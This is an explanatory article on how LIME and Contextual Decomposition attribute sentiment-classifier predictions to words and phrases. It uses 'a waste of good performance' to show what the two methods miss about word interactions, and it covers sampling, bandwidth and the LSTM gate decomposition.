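# LIME and Contextual Decomposition as explanations of sentiment predictions, and what they miss about how words combine

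## Sentiment classifiers, local explanations and the review "a waste of good performance"

Sentiment analysis is the task of working out from a text whether its writer thinks well or badly of something, such as a film or a restaurant. A sentiment classifier takes a review and outputs a label, usually POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, with a probability. The more accurate classifiers are neural networks, which give no reasons for their labels, so researchers have built methods that explain individual predictions afterwards. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) scores each word of the review by its contribution to the prediction. Contextual Decomposition (CD) does the same for a word or phrase that the user chooses.

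One objection to both LIME and Contextual Decomposition (CD) is that scoring pieces of a text separately hides how they work together. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) illustrates this with a five-word film review, "a waste of good performance", which the classifier correctly labels NEGATIVE. LIME picks out "waste" and CD picks out "waste of", but neither shows what the classifier did with "good". Whether the objection is fair depends on how a classifier processes the words.

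### From words to a probability

A network calculates with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, store these vectors in a table with one entry per vocabulary word. The numbers start random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, the paper that introduced CD, instead start from ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each.

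The network then combines the word vectors into one vector for the whole text, and a last layer turns that vector into one number per class, the class score. A function called softmax converts the class scores s into probabilities:

p(class j) = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all classes k)

With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the class scores. A difference of 0 in favour of NEGATIVE gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The first step of 2 therefore raises the probability by 38 percentage points and the second by only 10, so how far a word pushed the prediction depends on which scale is used. This matters when comparing the two methods, because Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME to explain the probability, whereas CD scores are on the scale of the class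 scores.

The criticism is about the middle step, where the word vectors combine. The simplest classifiers hardly combine them. A "bag of words" classifier ignores order and gives every word a fixed weight, so "good" counts the same wherever it appears. Even so, Murdoch and colleagues got 83.2% accuracy on short film reviews from a bag-of-words model, compared with 87.2% from a neural network that reads words in order. Socher and colleagues point out that in longer documents a few strongly worded terms can be enough to identify the sentiment. But fixed weights fail on hard cases of negation, and presumably on reviews like "a waste of good performance".

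The network in that comparison was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which goes through the word vectors from left to right and carries a memory along, the cell state c. At each word it updates the memory:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

Here g_t is the new content, ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and f_t and i_t are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory stays and how much of the new content enters. The network computes the gates and the new content from the current word and its state after the previous word. When it reaches "good", that state already reflects "a waste of", so the vector for "good" can have quite a different effect than it would at the start of a sentence. The state after the last word goes to the softmax.

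BERT belongs to a later family of networks, the transformers, which process all positions of a text at once. In each layer, an operation called self-attention gives every position a new vector, which is a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions. The weights come from comparing the positions with one another, using a formula given in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The formula does not depend on word order, so BERT first adds a position vector to each word's vector. The version that Chen and colleagues used has twelve such layers, and the vector for "good" can include information from "performance" to its right as easily as from "waste" to its left.

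A network that can take word order and context into account may still make little use of them. For each review, Chen and colleagues took the span (an unbroken run of words) that their explanation method ranked highest, put its words back at random places in the sentence, and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaging over 100 shufflings. On short film reviews, the probability fell by an average of 0.124 for BERT and only 0.020 for the LSTM. On longer reviews, the falls were 0.103 and 0.050. The top-ranked spans may differ between the two networks, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that BERT depends more on a phrase staying in one piece. It also leaves open the possibility that an LSTM often does something close to adding up words.

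These experiments draw on three public collections of reviews:

- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher and colleagues made from 11,855 sentences of film reviews, with human sentiment labels for the 215,154 phrases inside them as well.
- IMDB, which Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes as 25,000 "highly polar" film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing.
- Yelp polarity, 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses, from Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. One and two stars count as negative. The paper's text gives three and four stars as positive, where Murdoch and colleagues give four and five.

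SST is the most useful of these for questions about phrases because people rated its phrases as well as its whole sentences. Socher and colleagues found that most short phrases were rated neutral and that strong sentiment tended to build up in longer ones. If human readers find much of the sentiment in phrases rather than in single words, a classifier that imitates them well may have to do the same.

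### What a local explanation is for

A local explanation is an account of why a model made one particular prediction, rather than how it behaves in general. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, a word that matters a great deal across a whole collection may have no effect on the prediction for a particular review, and vice versa. For text, the explanation usually consists of attribution scores, which are numbers for how far each word or phrase pushed the prediction towards or away from a class. Software tends to display the score as a colour behind the word.

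Ribeiro and colleagues meant LIME to help people decide whether to act on a prediction, choose between two models, and find out what is wrong with a model. Their best example shows the last use, with a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that in one post it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Testing on the held-back posts could not reveal the fault, because they came from the same collection and had the same quirks.

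A list of words was enough there because the fault lay in single words. Sun and colleagues give a small example where single words are not enough. In "the movie is fascinating", the word "fascinating" contributes most to a POSITIVE label. In "the movie is not fascinating", the part that matters is the span "not fascinating". To check whether a classifier has handled the negation correctly, we need to see how the two words together affected its prediction.

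The people who use such explanations are mostly those who build and study models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Respondents could name several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Attribution methods, the class that includes LIME and CD, were the most popular, with 24 users. Researchers now publish more on other methods. Of 617 papers on explanation at three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, the same team found that 18% were on attribution and 31% on methods that look for human concepts inside a network.

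It is less clear how well this serves the users. About three quarters of the 34 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, though people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. Fifteen said that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not checked whether it matched the model or had assumed that it did. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in industry and universities who work specifically on language, and 73% of them reported low satisfaction with current methods. Both samples are small. Still, users who cannot check an explanation will tend to take it at face value, so it matters what a highlighted "waste" does and does not imply.

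### What the highlighted words leave open

The opening figure in Chen and colleagues' paper shows the explanations of the review side by side. Each word or phrase is a block, coloured by its contribution to the NEGATIVE prediction. The figure gives no numbers, so a reader cannot add up the contributions or work out how much "good" changed the output. The caption does not name the classifier, but it was probably an LSTM, since Murdoch and colleagues designed CD for LSTMs and Chen and colleagues explain an LSTM's prediction for nearly the same sentence in their appendix.

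From the LIME explanation they take the keyword "waste", and from the CD explanation the phrase "waste of". Their objection is that neither shows how the words combined to produce the prediction, and they put it as a question: how did "good", or a phrase with "good" in it, contribute to a NEGATIVE label? (Their own answer is a tree of scored spans, in which "waste of good" comes out as the most important.)

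Quite different classifiers would give this review the same label. One might ignore "good" and rely on "waste" alone. Another might treat "good" as positive, as it does everywhere else, but give "waste" more weight. A third might treat "good" as negative here, because wasting a good performance is worse than wasting a mediocre one. "Waste" could be the most important word for all three, yet they would behave differently on other reviews, so someone debugging the classifier would want to know which one they had.

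### The interaction between "waste" and "good"

The difference is easiest to see in a model small enough to write down in full. The model below is invented. Only "waste" and "good" affect its output, so four cases describe it completely. The score is the class score for NEGATIVE minus the class score for POSITIVE, and the last column converts it into a probability.

| Words present | Score towards NEGATIVE | Probability of NEGATIVE |
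|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| "waste" alone | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| "good" alone | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| both | 2.3 | 0.91 |

The third classifier counts "good" as evidence of a negative review here. On its own, the word lowers the score by 1.5, as expected of praise, but beside "waste" it raises the score by 0.3, from 2.0 to 2.3. If the model simply added the effects of the two words, the score with both present would be 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. The label would still be NEGATIVE, but with a probability of only 0.62.

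The gap between 2.3 and 0.5 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect of two words that is not the sum of their separate effects. Writing f for the model's output, the definition is

interaction = f(both) − f("waste") − f("good") + f(neither)

and for this model it comes to 2.3 − 2.0 − (−1.5) + 0 = 1.8. The last term is there because each separate effect is a change from the case with neither word. Here that case happens to score 0, which a real classifier would seldom oblige with.

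The same 1.8 is also the change in the effect of "good" when "waste" is present, from −1.5 to +0.3, and the change in the effect of "waste" when "good" is present, from 2.0 to 3.8. The definition is symmetrical, so the number belongs to the pair rather than to either word.

Like any attribution score, an interaction depends on the scale. Chen and colleagues' measure uses the same four terms but takes them as probabilities, which gives about 0.35 for the example. Changing the scale can even produce an interaction where there was none. The purely additive model, with its score of 0.5 for both words, has an interaction of exactly zero in scores but about 0.06 in probabilities, because softmax compresses large differences more than small ones.

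## Scoring single words with LIME

LIME removes words from a review, runs the classifier on what remains and records the output, which gives the same kind of data as the table above. The invented model had only four cases, but a review with 20 different words has more than a million, so LIME condenses the results into one score per word. It fits a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the classifier near one input, and takes the scores from that model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a method that works for any classifier, so LIME uses only the classifier's outputs. The same procedure works on a bag-of-words model, an LSTM or BERT.

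### Deleting words at random

LIME first represents the review as a word-presence vector, which has one entry for each distinct word, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. For "a waste of good performance" the vector is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Only the surrogate uses this vector; the classifier still receives text as usual.

LIME then makes perturbed texts, which are copies of the review with some words deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe the procedure in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. For each copy, LIME chooses how many words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. It makes 5,000 copies by default. The table gives an example for each number of deletions and the weight such a copy has in the later fit.

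| Words deleted | Example | Presence vector | Different texts possible | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a waste of performance" | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 5 | 0.91 |
| 2 | "waste good performance" | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | "good performance" | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | "waste" | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.09 |
| 5 | (no text) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.0003 |

About 1,000 of the 5,000 copies fall in each row. About 1,000 have no text at all, but their weight is so low that they hardly count. A review this short has only 31 different perturbed texts, so one could run the classifier once on each instead of sampling at random. A review with 13 different words has 8,191, which is more than the default sample.

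When LIME deletes a word, it deletes every occurrence. If "good" appears in a review both in praise ("good fun") and in a complaint ("a waste of good actors"), it gets a single score that blends the two different uses. The remaining words keep their order, so an LSTM or BERT still receives them in sequence, but the surrogate receives only the presence vector, which doesn't record word order. LIME also never shuffles or adds words, so it can test the effect of removing "not" from a review that contains "not good", but not the effect of adding "not" to a review that contains only "good".

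The LIME documentation describes a second mode for classifiers that use word order. In this mode, each position in the text has its own feature, and the software replaces a word with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. An LSTM and BERT both use word order, so the documentation's advice implies using this mode for them, but it is not the default. The dianna package's *lime_text* turns this mode on by default, and the ferret package replaces the word with a mask. Two people can therefore report LIME scores for the same prediction after changing the text in different ways.

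### Fitting the linear model

LIME next weights each perturbed text by its closeness to the original review. It measures closeness by the cosine distance between the two presence vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. If s of the d different words are missing, the distance is

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

and the software computes the weight as

π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

where ν is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The default is 0.25. (In the software the setting reads 25, because the code multiplies distances by 100.) With one of five words missing, D is 1 − √0.8 = 0.106, which gives the weight of 0.91 in the table. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight depends only on how many words are missing. Losing "waste" therefore counts as no bigger a change to the review than losing "a".

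The surrogate g is a linear model, which gives each word a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of the words that are present. Ribeiro and colleagues state the goal in a general form. Out of a family of simple models, LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the output of the classifier, L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood of the review x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For text, L is a weighted squared loss:

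L(f, g, π_x) = sum over all perturbed texts of π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a perturbed text and z′ its presence vector. Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so in effect it forbids longer explanations.

Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so the paper approximates them with K-Lasso. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. When the penalty is large enough, all coefficients are zero, and as it shrinks, words enter the model one after another. K-Lasso selects K words from this sequence and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

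The software uses the lasso only if the user asks for it. Otherwise, if K is six or less, it adds words to the model one at a time. For larger K, including the default of ten, it fits all the words together and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. At the default settings, with 5,000 samples, the penalty shrinks the coefficients for the five-word review by less than half of one percent. With only 50 samples, it would shrink them by about a fifth.

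The user then sees up to K words with their coefficients, usually as a bar chart or as colours in the text. The software also returns R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model accounts for. A low R² indicates that the word scores describe the classifier poorly around this review. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested giving users an estimate of this kind, but displays of highlighted words usually omit it.

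LIME gives sensible results on simple classifiers. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the text contains a certain word and 0 if it does not. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough samples, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all other words 0. They also found that, for a linear classifier built on weighted word counts, each word's score is roughly proportional to its coefficient times its weighted count in the review. Rules that need two words at once are harder for LIME to explain.

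### Probability or logit, and how many words to show

Ribeiro and colleagues fit the surrogate to the probability of a class, but one can also fit it to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which for two classes is the difference between the class scores. The choice affects even the additive model from the previous section, in which "waste" adds 2.0 to the score towards NEGATIVE and "good" subtracts 1.5. Fitted to the logit, LIME returns 2.0 and −1.5, apart from the slight shrinkage, and zero for the other three words. Fitted to the probability, it returns about 0.42 for "waste", meaning that the word's presence raises the surrogate's probability of NEGATIVE by about 42 percentage points, and about −0.28 for "good". The ratio between the sizes of the two scores rises from 1.3 to 1.5, and "a", "of" and "performance" each get a score of about −0.003, although they don't affect the model's output.

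Those changes are small, but the scale matters more when the classifier is very confident. Softmax compresses large differences between class scores, so a word can then have a substantial effect on those scores near the original text and still look unimportant when LIME explains the probability. However, people find probabilities easier to read, and with two classes, each word's score for POSITIVE is its score for NEGATIVE with the sign reversed.

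The number of words shown, K, depends partly on how much a reader can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten words in their simulations and six in an experiment where people had to choose the better of two classifiers. With the default of ten, all five words of "a waste of good performance" get a score, but with a K of one, "good" would disappear from the explanation. The software also refits the model to the words it keeps, so changing K can slightly change their scores.

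### How the bandwidth can change a sign

The bandwidth matters more than K and is harder to choose well. It determines which copies count as near the review. At the default of 0.25, copies of the five-word review with one, two and three words missing have weights of 0.91, 0.67 and 0.34. At 0.1, the weights would be 0.57, 0.08 and 0.001, so LIME's scores would depend almost entirely on copies with a single word missing.

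Mardaoui and Garreau show a case where changing the bandwidth reverses an explanation. In one text, the score of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Someone using the default would conclude that "came" supported the prediction, while someone using the narrower neighbourhood would conclude the opposite. The documentation of eli5, another implementation of LIME, has a similar warning that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

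The positive and negative scores may both be correct. A word can lower the output when most of the review is intact and raise it when few other words remain, and a linear model has to average over the two situations. But the software reports only one number, and Mardaoui and Garreau, who are critical of the default bandwidth, know of no principled way to choose one. "Came" is one of their extreme cases, though. For a small decision tree that looked for particular words, bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35 changed the size of the scores but not the ranking of the words.

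The default neighbourhood is also wider than the word "local" suggests. The software draws the number of deletions uniformly, so about half of the perturbed versions of a long review have lost more than half of their words. LIME gives these texts less weight, but together they still carry about 18% of the total. An explanation of a 200-word review therefore depends partly on how the classifier treats 50 or 80 scattered words from it.

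### How many samples are enough

Because the deletions are random, running LIME twice on the same review gives slightly different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method was fairly robust to this noise, since distant samples have little weight. Later researchers have been less confident, and *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on choosing LIME's samples more efficiently, describes instability between runs as the most common criticism of the method.

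Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores do settle down eventually. For any classifier with a bounded output there is a fixed set of scores β, which depends only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. The scores from n samples lie within a distance ε of β, with probability at least 1 − η, once n exceeds a constant times

max{M² · d⁹ · exp(10/ν²), M · d⁵ · exp(5/ν²)} · log(8d/η) / ε²

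where M is the bound on the output (1 for a probability) and d the number of different words. The proof leaves out the ridge penalty and the selection of K words. It is about classifiers that read a text as a list of weighted word counts, but the convergence argument only needs the output to be bounded, so it should carry over to an LSTM or BERT.

The formula is no help in choosing how many samples to use. Doubling the number of words multiplies the first term by 512. At the default bandwidth, exp(10/ν²) is exp(160), or about 3 × 10^69, even for a review with only 31 different perturbed texts. Mardaoui and Garreau themselves suspect that the ninth power of d is too pessimistic. At 5,000 samples, they saw no loss of accuracy when they went from a text with 29 different words to one with 52, but at 50 samples the scores varied wildly over 100 runs.

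Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, worked with a network that reads cancer pathology reports, which are much longer than SST sentences. They had used LIME on such reports in earlier work, but stable results took a lot of computation because of the length. To explain thousands of predictions, they switched to a method based on the network's gradients, which needed less computation. The default is probably adequate for a sentence from SST, but there is less reason to trust it on a long IMDB review.

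Factors other than length also affect how consistently LIME selects words. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and recorded which words it selected. For one post in a test on electronics and cryptography, it selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. In a test on Christianity and atheism, different runs could select different words for the same post, and many of the frequently selected words were uninformative. The selections plausibly varied because several words had nearly equal scores, so a little noise could change their order.

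A simple precaution is to run LIME several times and compare the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for document images, using the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs, and the same measure would work for words. Fixing the random seed is not a substitute, because it only reproduces the scores from one arbitrary draw.

Researchers also use "stability" to mean that an explanation stays the same when somebody slightly rewords the text. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) points out that the two kinds of stability are easy to confuse in experiments on text. If LIME's scores already vary from run to run, some of the change after a rewording is only sampling noise, and the experiment makes LIME look more sensitive to wording than it is. Users who see a single odd explanation have a similar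 problem. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), users cannot tell where inconsistencies in explanations come from, so they may doubt the classifier when the fault lies in the sampling.

### The cost of running LIME on language models

More samples would remove most of the noise, but each one requires running the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples on a laptop. Language models are slower. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) measured 5.67 seconds to explain a BERT classifier's prediction for a short sentence with only 256 perturbed texts, about a twentieth of LIME's default.

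PLEX avoids the perturbed texts by training a second network to predict the scores that LIME would give. It takes BERT's vector for a word and BERT's vector for the whole text, passes both through the same small network, and uses the similarity of the two results as the word's score. The training data are LIME explanations of about 400 sentences per class. A second version learns from SHAP, a related method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. After training, PLEX explains a short sentence in 0.52 seconds.

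To set up PLEX for each classifier, Rahulamathavan and colleagues spent about an hour producing LIME explanations and about six hours training the network. At the speeds just given, it would take almost 5,000 explanations to recover that time, though fewer if the alternative is LIME with its full 5,000 samples. Unlike LIME, PLEX also needs access to the vectors inside the model.

PLEX agrees only moderately with LIME. In a test on classifying emotions, the two methods chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in LIME's own scores, which no network could learn to predict. PLEX produces roughly the same scores as LIME, only faster, so any fault in what LIME measures also affects PLEX.

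LIME is nonetheless still widely used. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a paper on displaying explanations in right-to-left languages, attributes this to LIME working with any model and being faster than computing SHAP exactly.

### The objection that deletion produces broken text

Another problem is that many perturbed texts are not grammatical English, and more computing power would not fix this. Deleting "waste" from the review leaves "a of good performance". A classifier trained on real reviews has not been trained on such strings, so its output on them may be a poor guide to how it handles normal sentences. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, consider this the main weakness of LIME on text. They argue that the outputs on broken text add noise to the linear fit and can make its coefficients misleading.

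How serious this is depends on the classifier. Training on SST's labelled phrases as well as whole sentences at least exposes a classifier to fragments like "good performance", and broken grammar does not affect a bag-of-words model. LIME also correctly records the probability that the classifier gives to "a of good performance", but it is doubtful whether that probability helps explain the prediction for the original review.

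Mihaila and colleagues' alternative, also called LIME-LLM, chooses which words to mask and has a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, fill the gaps with new words while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The language model has to preserve the classifier's original label in half of the texts and push the text towards the opposite label in the other half. Each choice of masks yields one text, for a total of 20. LIME-LLM then runs the classifier on these texts and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does.

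An earlier method, LLiMe (Angiulli et al., 2025), also used a language model but let it paraphrase the text freely. The objection is that a paraphrase can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so nobody can tell which change affected the output. Keeping the unmasked words fixed is meant to prevent that.

Mihaila and colleagues compared the methods on 50 reviews that a BERT-base classifier had labelled correctly. The reviews came from SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels. Two people marked the words that mattered for the sentiment, and the team measured how well each method's scores separated marked from unmarked words. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores give 0.5. LIME-LLM reached 0.681, 34% above LIME's 0.510, and LLiMe got 0.439. Integrated Gradients, which uses the network's internals,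 came close to LIME-LLM with 0.665 and did better on a second measure that gives more weight to precision (0.483 against 0.425).

All of this measures plausibility, which is agreement with what people would have marked themselves, and not faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model computes. If a classifier relied on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation would highlight that word and lose points. LIME's most useful result in the newsgroup example was that the classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host", and that explanation would have scored badly on this test.

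LIME-LLM also risks circularity, because it deliberately masks words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and its language model can identify which words people find positive or negative. Some of the agreement with human markings may therefore come from the language model and not from the classifier. When the team replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, the result on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578, even though the classifier and the reviews were the same. Twenty texts are also very few for a linear fit. For a 20-word review, the linear model has about as many coefficients as data points.

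LIME's figures in the comparison are suspiciously low. It was at chance on sentiment and well below chance on the other two tasks, with 0.336 on hate speech and 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences. Noise from broken text would pull the result towards 0.5, not below it. To get 0.255, LIME must have systematically scored the marked words lower than the rest. The scores may have been for the wrong class, since the software explains class 1 unless the user asks for another, but this is a guess.

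Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, but that number comes from the software's default for tables. The default for text is 25. If they used 0.75 on text, a copy of a 20-word review with one word missing would have a weight of 0.003, and a copy with two words missing would have almost none. Either fault would make the 34% a poor estimate of how much fluent text improves on deletion.

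Filling the gaps also changes what a score measures. Deleting "good" leaves "a waste of performance", and the change in the output measures the effect of including the word. If a language model replaces "good" with "brilliant" or "mediocre", the change measures the effect of "good" compared with that substitute. This comparison is natural because reviewers choose between such words, but it makes the scores depend on which substitutes the language model generates.

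## Scoring phrases with Contextual Decomposition

Contextual Decomposition (CD) scores a phrase without changing the text, so it needs no substitute for a deleted word. The user chooses a phrase, and CD runs the LSTM on the whole review. Murdoch and colleagues write each state the network computes as the exact sum of two vectors: β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which contains everything that involves other words. The β part of the last state gives the phrase its score.

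### What CD has to split

The memory update given earlier is one of six formulas that an LSTM applies at each word, starting from the word's vector x_t and the states after the previous word. W and V are matrices of weights, and b stands for the biases, which are constants that do not depend on the text. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh into the range from −1 to 1.

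| Vector | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + V_f h_(t−1) + b_f) | sets how much of the old memory stays |
| input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + V_i h_(t−1) + b_i) | sets how much new content enters |
| output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + V_o h_(t−1) + b_o) | sets how much of the memory the network passes on |
| new content | g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_(t−1) + b_g) | proposes an addition to the memory |
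| cell state | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t | holds the memory |
| hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | feeds the next step and, after the last word, the softmax |

CD splits h_t into β_t + γ_t and c_t into β^c_t + γ^c_t, with all four parts starting at zero. Multiplying by weights keeps the parts separate, since V(β + γ) = Vβ + Vγ. The current word's contribution goes to the phrase part, β, if the word belongs to the phrase, and to the remainder, γ, otherwise. σ, tanh and the products in the last two rows are harder to split, because the phrase and the rest jointly affect their results.

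### Dividing tanh between the phrase and the rest

Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to the input of tanh and everything else contributes −1.5. The network computes tanh(−0.5), which is −0.46. Applying tanh to each contribution separately gives 0.76 and −0.91, which add up to −0.14 instead of −0.46, so CD cannot split the output this way.

How much the phrase changes the output depends on whether the rest is already there. Starting from zero, adding the phrase raises the output from 0 to 0.76. If the rest comes first, adding the phrase raises the output from −0.91 to −0.46, an increase of only 0.44. Nothing in the network says which input should come first, so CD takes the average of the two increases, about 0.60. The same calculation for the rest gives −0.91 and −1.22, with an average of −1.06, and 0.60 − 1.06 is −0.46, as it should be. For two inputs y₁ and y₂, the share of y₁ is

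L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₂ + y₁) − tanh(y₂)]

With more inputs, CD averages over all the orders in which one could add them. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players and is also the basis of SHAP.

By the earlier definition, the interaction between the phrase and the rest is 0.91 − 0.76 − 0.46 + 0 here, or about −0.32. Averaging assigns half of it to each side, which is why the phrase gets 0.60 and not 0.76. β therefore includes half of every interaction inside tanh, although it is meant to hold only what comes from the phrase alone.

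A gate has a third input, the bias, which belongs to neither side. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always added the bias first and averaged only over the orders of the other inputs. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, write the phrase's share under this rule as

β′ = ½ [σ(β + γ + b) − σ(γ + b)] + ½ [σ(β + b) − σ(b)]

Contextual Decomposition assigns all of σ(b) to the bias. This also accounts for σ(0), which is 0.5 and would be left unassigned if differences started from σ(0).

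In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) object that the biases get too large a share if they always come first, because that share then doesn't depend on the size of the other inputs. They average over every order instead. They noticed the effect of the order only after reviewers had read their paper, and correcting it changed their figures but not their conclusions.

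### Multiplying out the gates

Each gate is now a sum of a phrase part, a rest part and a bias part, for instance f = f^β + f^γ + f^b. Substituting these sums into the formula for the cell state and multiplying out gives 15 products, six from the forget gate and the old memory and nine from the input gate and the new content. CD then has to assign each product to β or γ.

The principle is that a product belongs to the phrase if one factor comes from the phrase and the other comes from the phrase or a bias. Five products qualify:

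β^c_t = f^β ⊙ β^c_(t−1) + f^b ⊙ β^c_(t−1) + i^β ⊙ g^β + i^β ⊙ g^b + i^b ⊙ g^β

The other ten go to γ^c_t. Some of them have nothing to do with the phrase, such as i^γ ⊙ g^γ. Others combine the phrase with its context, such as f^γ ⊙ β^c_(t−1), in which other words change how much of the phrase the network remembers. (This is the layout of Jumelet and colleagues, who add the current word to the phrase or rest input before splitting the gate. Murdoch and colleagues split it off as a separate, fourth input, which means more orders to average over but the same assignment of products.)

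CD assigns the product f^b ⊙ β^c_(t−1) to the phrase. Because the forget gate's bias keeps some of the memory regardless of the text, the phrase part can last to the end of the review.

Murdoch and colleagues put the product of two biases, i^b ⊙ g^b, into γ, so γ is not zero even when the phrase is the whole review and there are no other words. Jumelet and colleagues follow a later version of CD and assign this product to the phrase whenever the current word is inside it. The whole review then gets the whole score, except for any contribution from the network's initial state.

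The last step of the recursion splits tanh(c_t) by the averaging rule and multiplies both parts by the output gate:

β_t = o_t ⊙ L(β^c_t)

γ_t = o_t ⊙ L(γ^c_t)

Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate. They found that splitting it, as they do the forget gate, did not improve the results. Jumelet and colleagues do split it.

After the last word T, the weights W of the final layer turn β_T into one number per class, Wβ_T. When reviews have two classes, Murdoch and colleagues use the difference between the two numbers as the phrase's score. This score can be read like a coefficient in logistic regression, so a score of 1 towards NEGATIVE multiplies the odds of that label by about 2.7.

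### "Waste of", word by word

Chen and colleagues show a CD explanation of "a waste of good performance". To get it, someone has to specify the phrase "waste of", which puts "waste" and "of" inside the phrase and the other three words outside.

| Word | Side | What enters the phrase part of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | rest | nothing |
| "waste" | phrase | new content from "waste", alone or multiplied by a bias |
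| "of" | phrase | what "of", "waste" and the biases keep of the earlier phrase part, plus new content from the two words |
| "good" | rest | what the state after "waste of" and the biases keep of the phrase part, plus new content from that state |
| "performance" | rest | the same again, one step later |

CD keeps all the products between "waste" and "of" inside β, so the score of "waste of" can differ from the sum of the two words' scores. The phrase score therefore adds information that a list of word scores doesn't contain.

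The effect of "good" is harder to follow because it ends up in several places. CD assigns the word's own contribution to γ, along with the products of "good" and "waste of". In an example with invented numbers, one memory entry has a phrase part of 1 and a rest part of 0 after "waste of". On reading "good", the network computes a forget gate of 0.7, which CD splits into 0.1 from the phrase, −0.2 from the rest and 0.8 from the bias. The network keeps 0.7 of the entry, which CD records as 0.9 in β and −0.2 in γ. If the −0.2 in the gate came from "good", then "good" made the network forget part of what it had stored from "waste of", but the score of "waste of" does not include this loss.

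Conversely, the state after "waste of" may change how far the input gate opens for "good", and so how much of the content of "good" enters the memory. Contextual Decomposition also assigns this product, i^β ⊙ g^γ, to γ, along with the contributions of "a" and "performance". If the classifier has learned that wasting something good is worse than wasting something mediocre, much of what it learned could end up in γ, where nothing distinguishes it from the other contributions.

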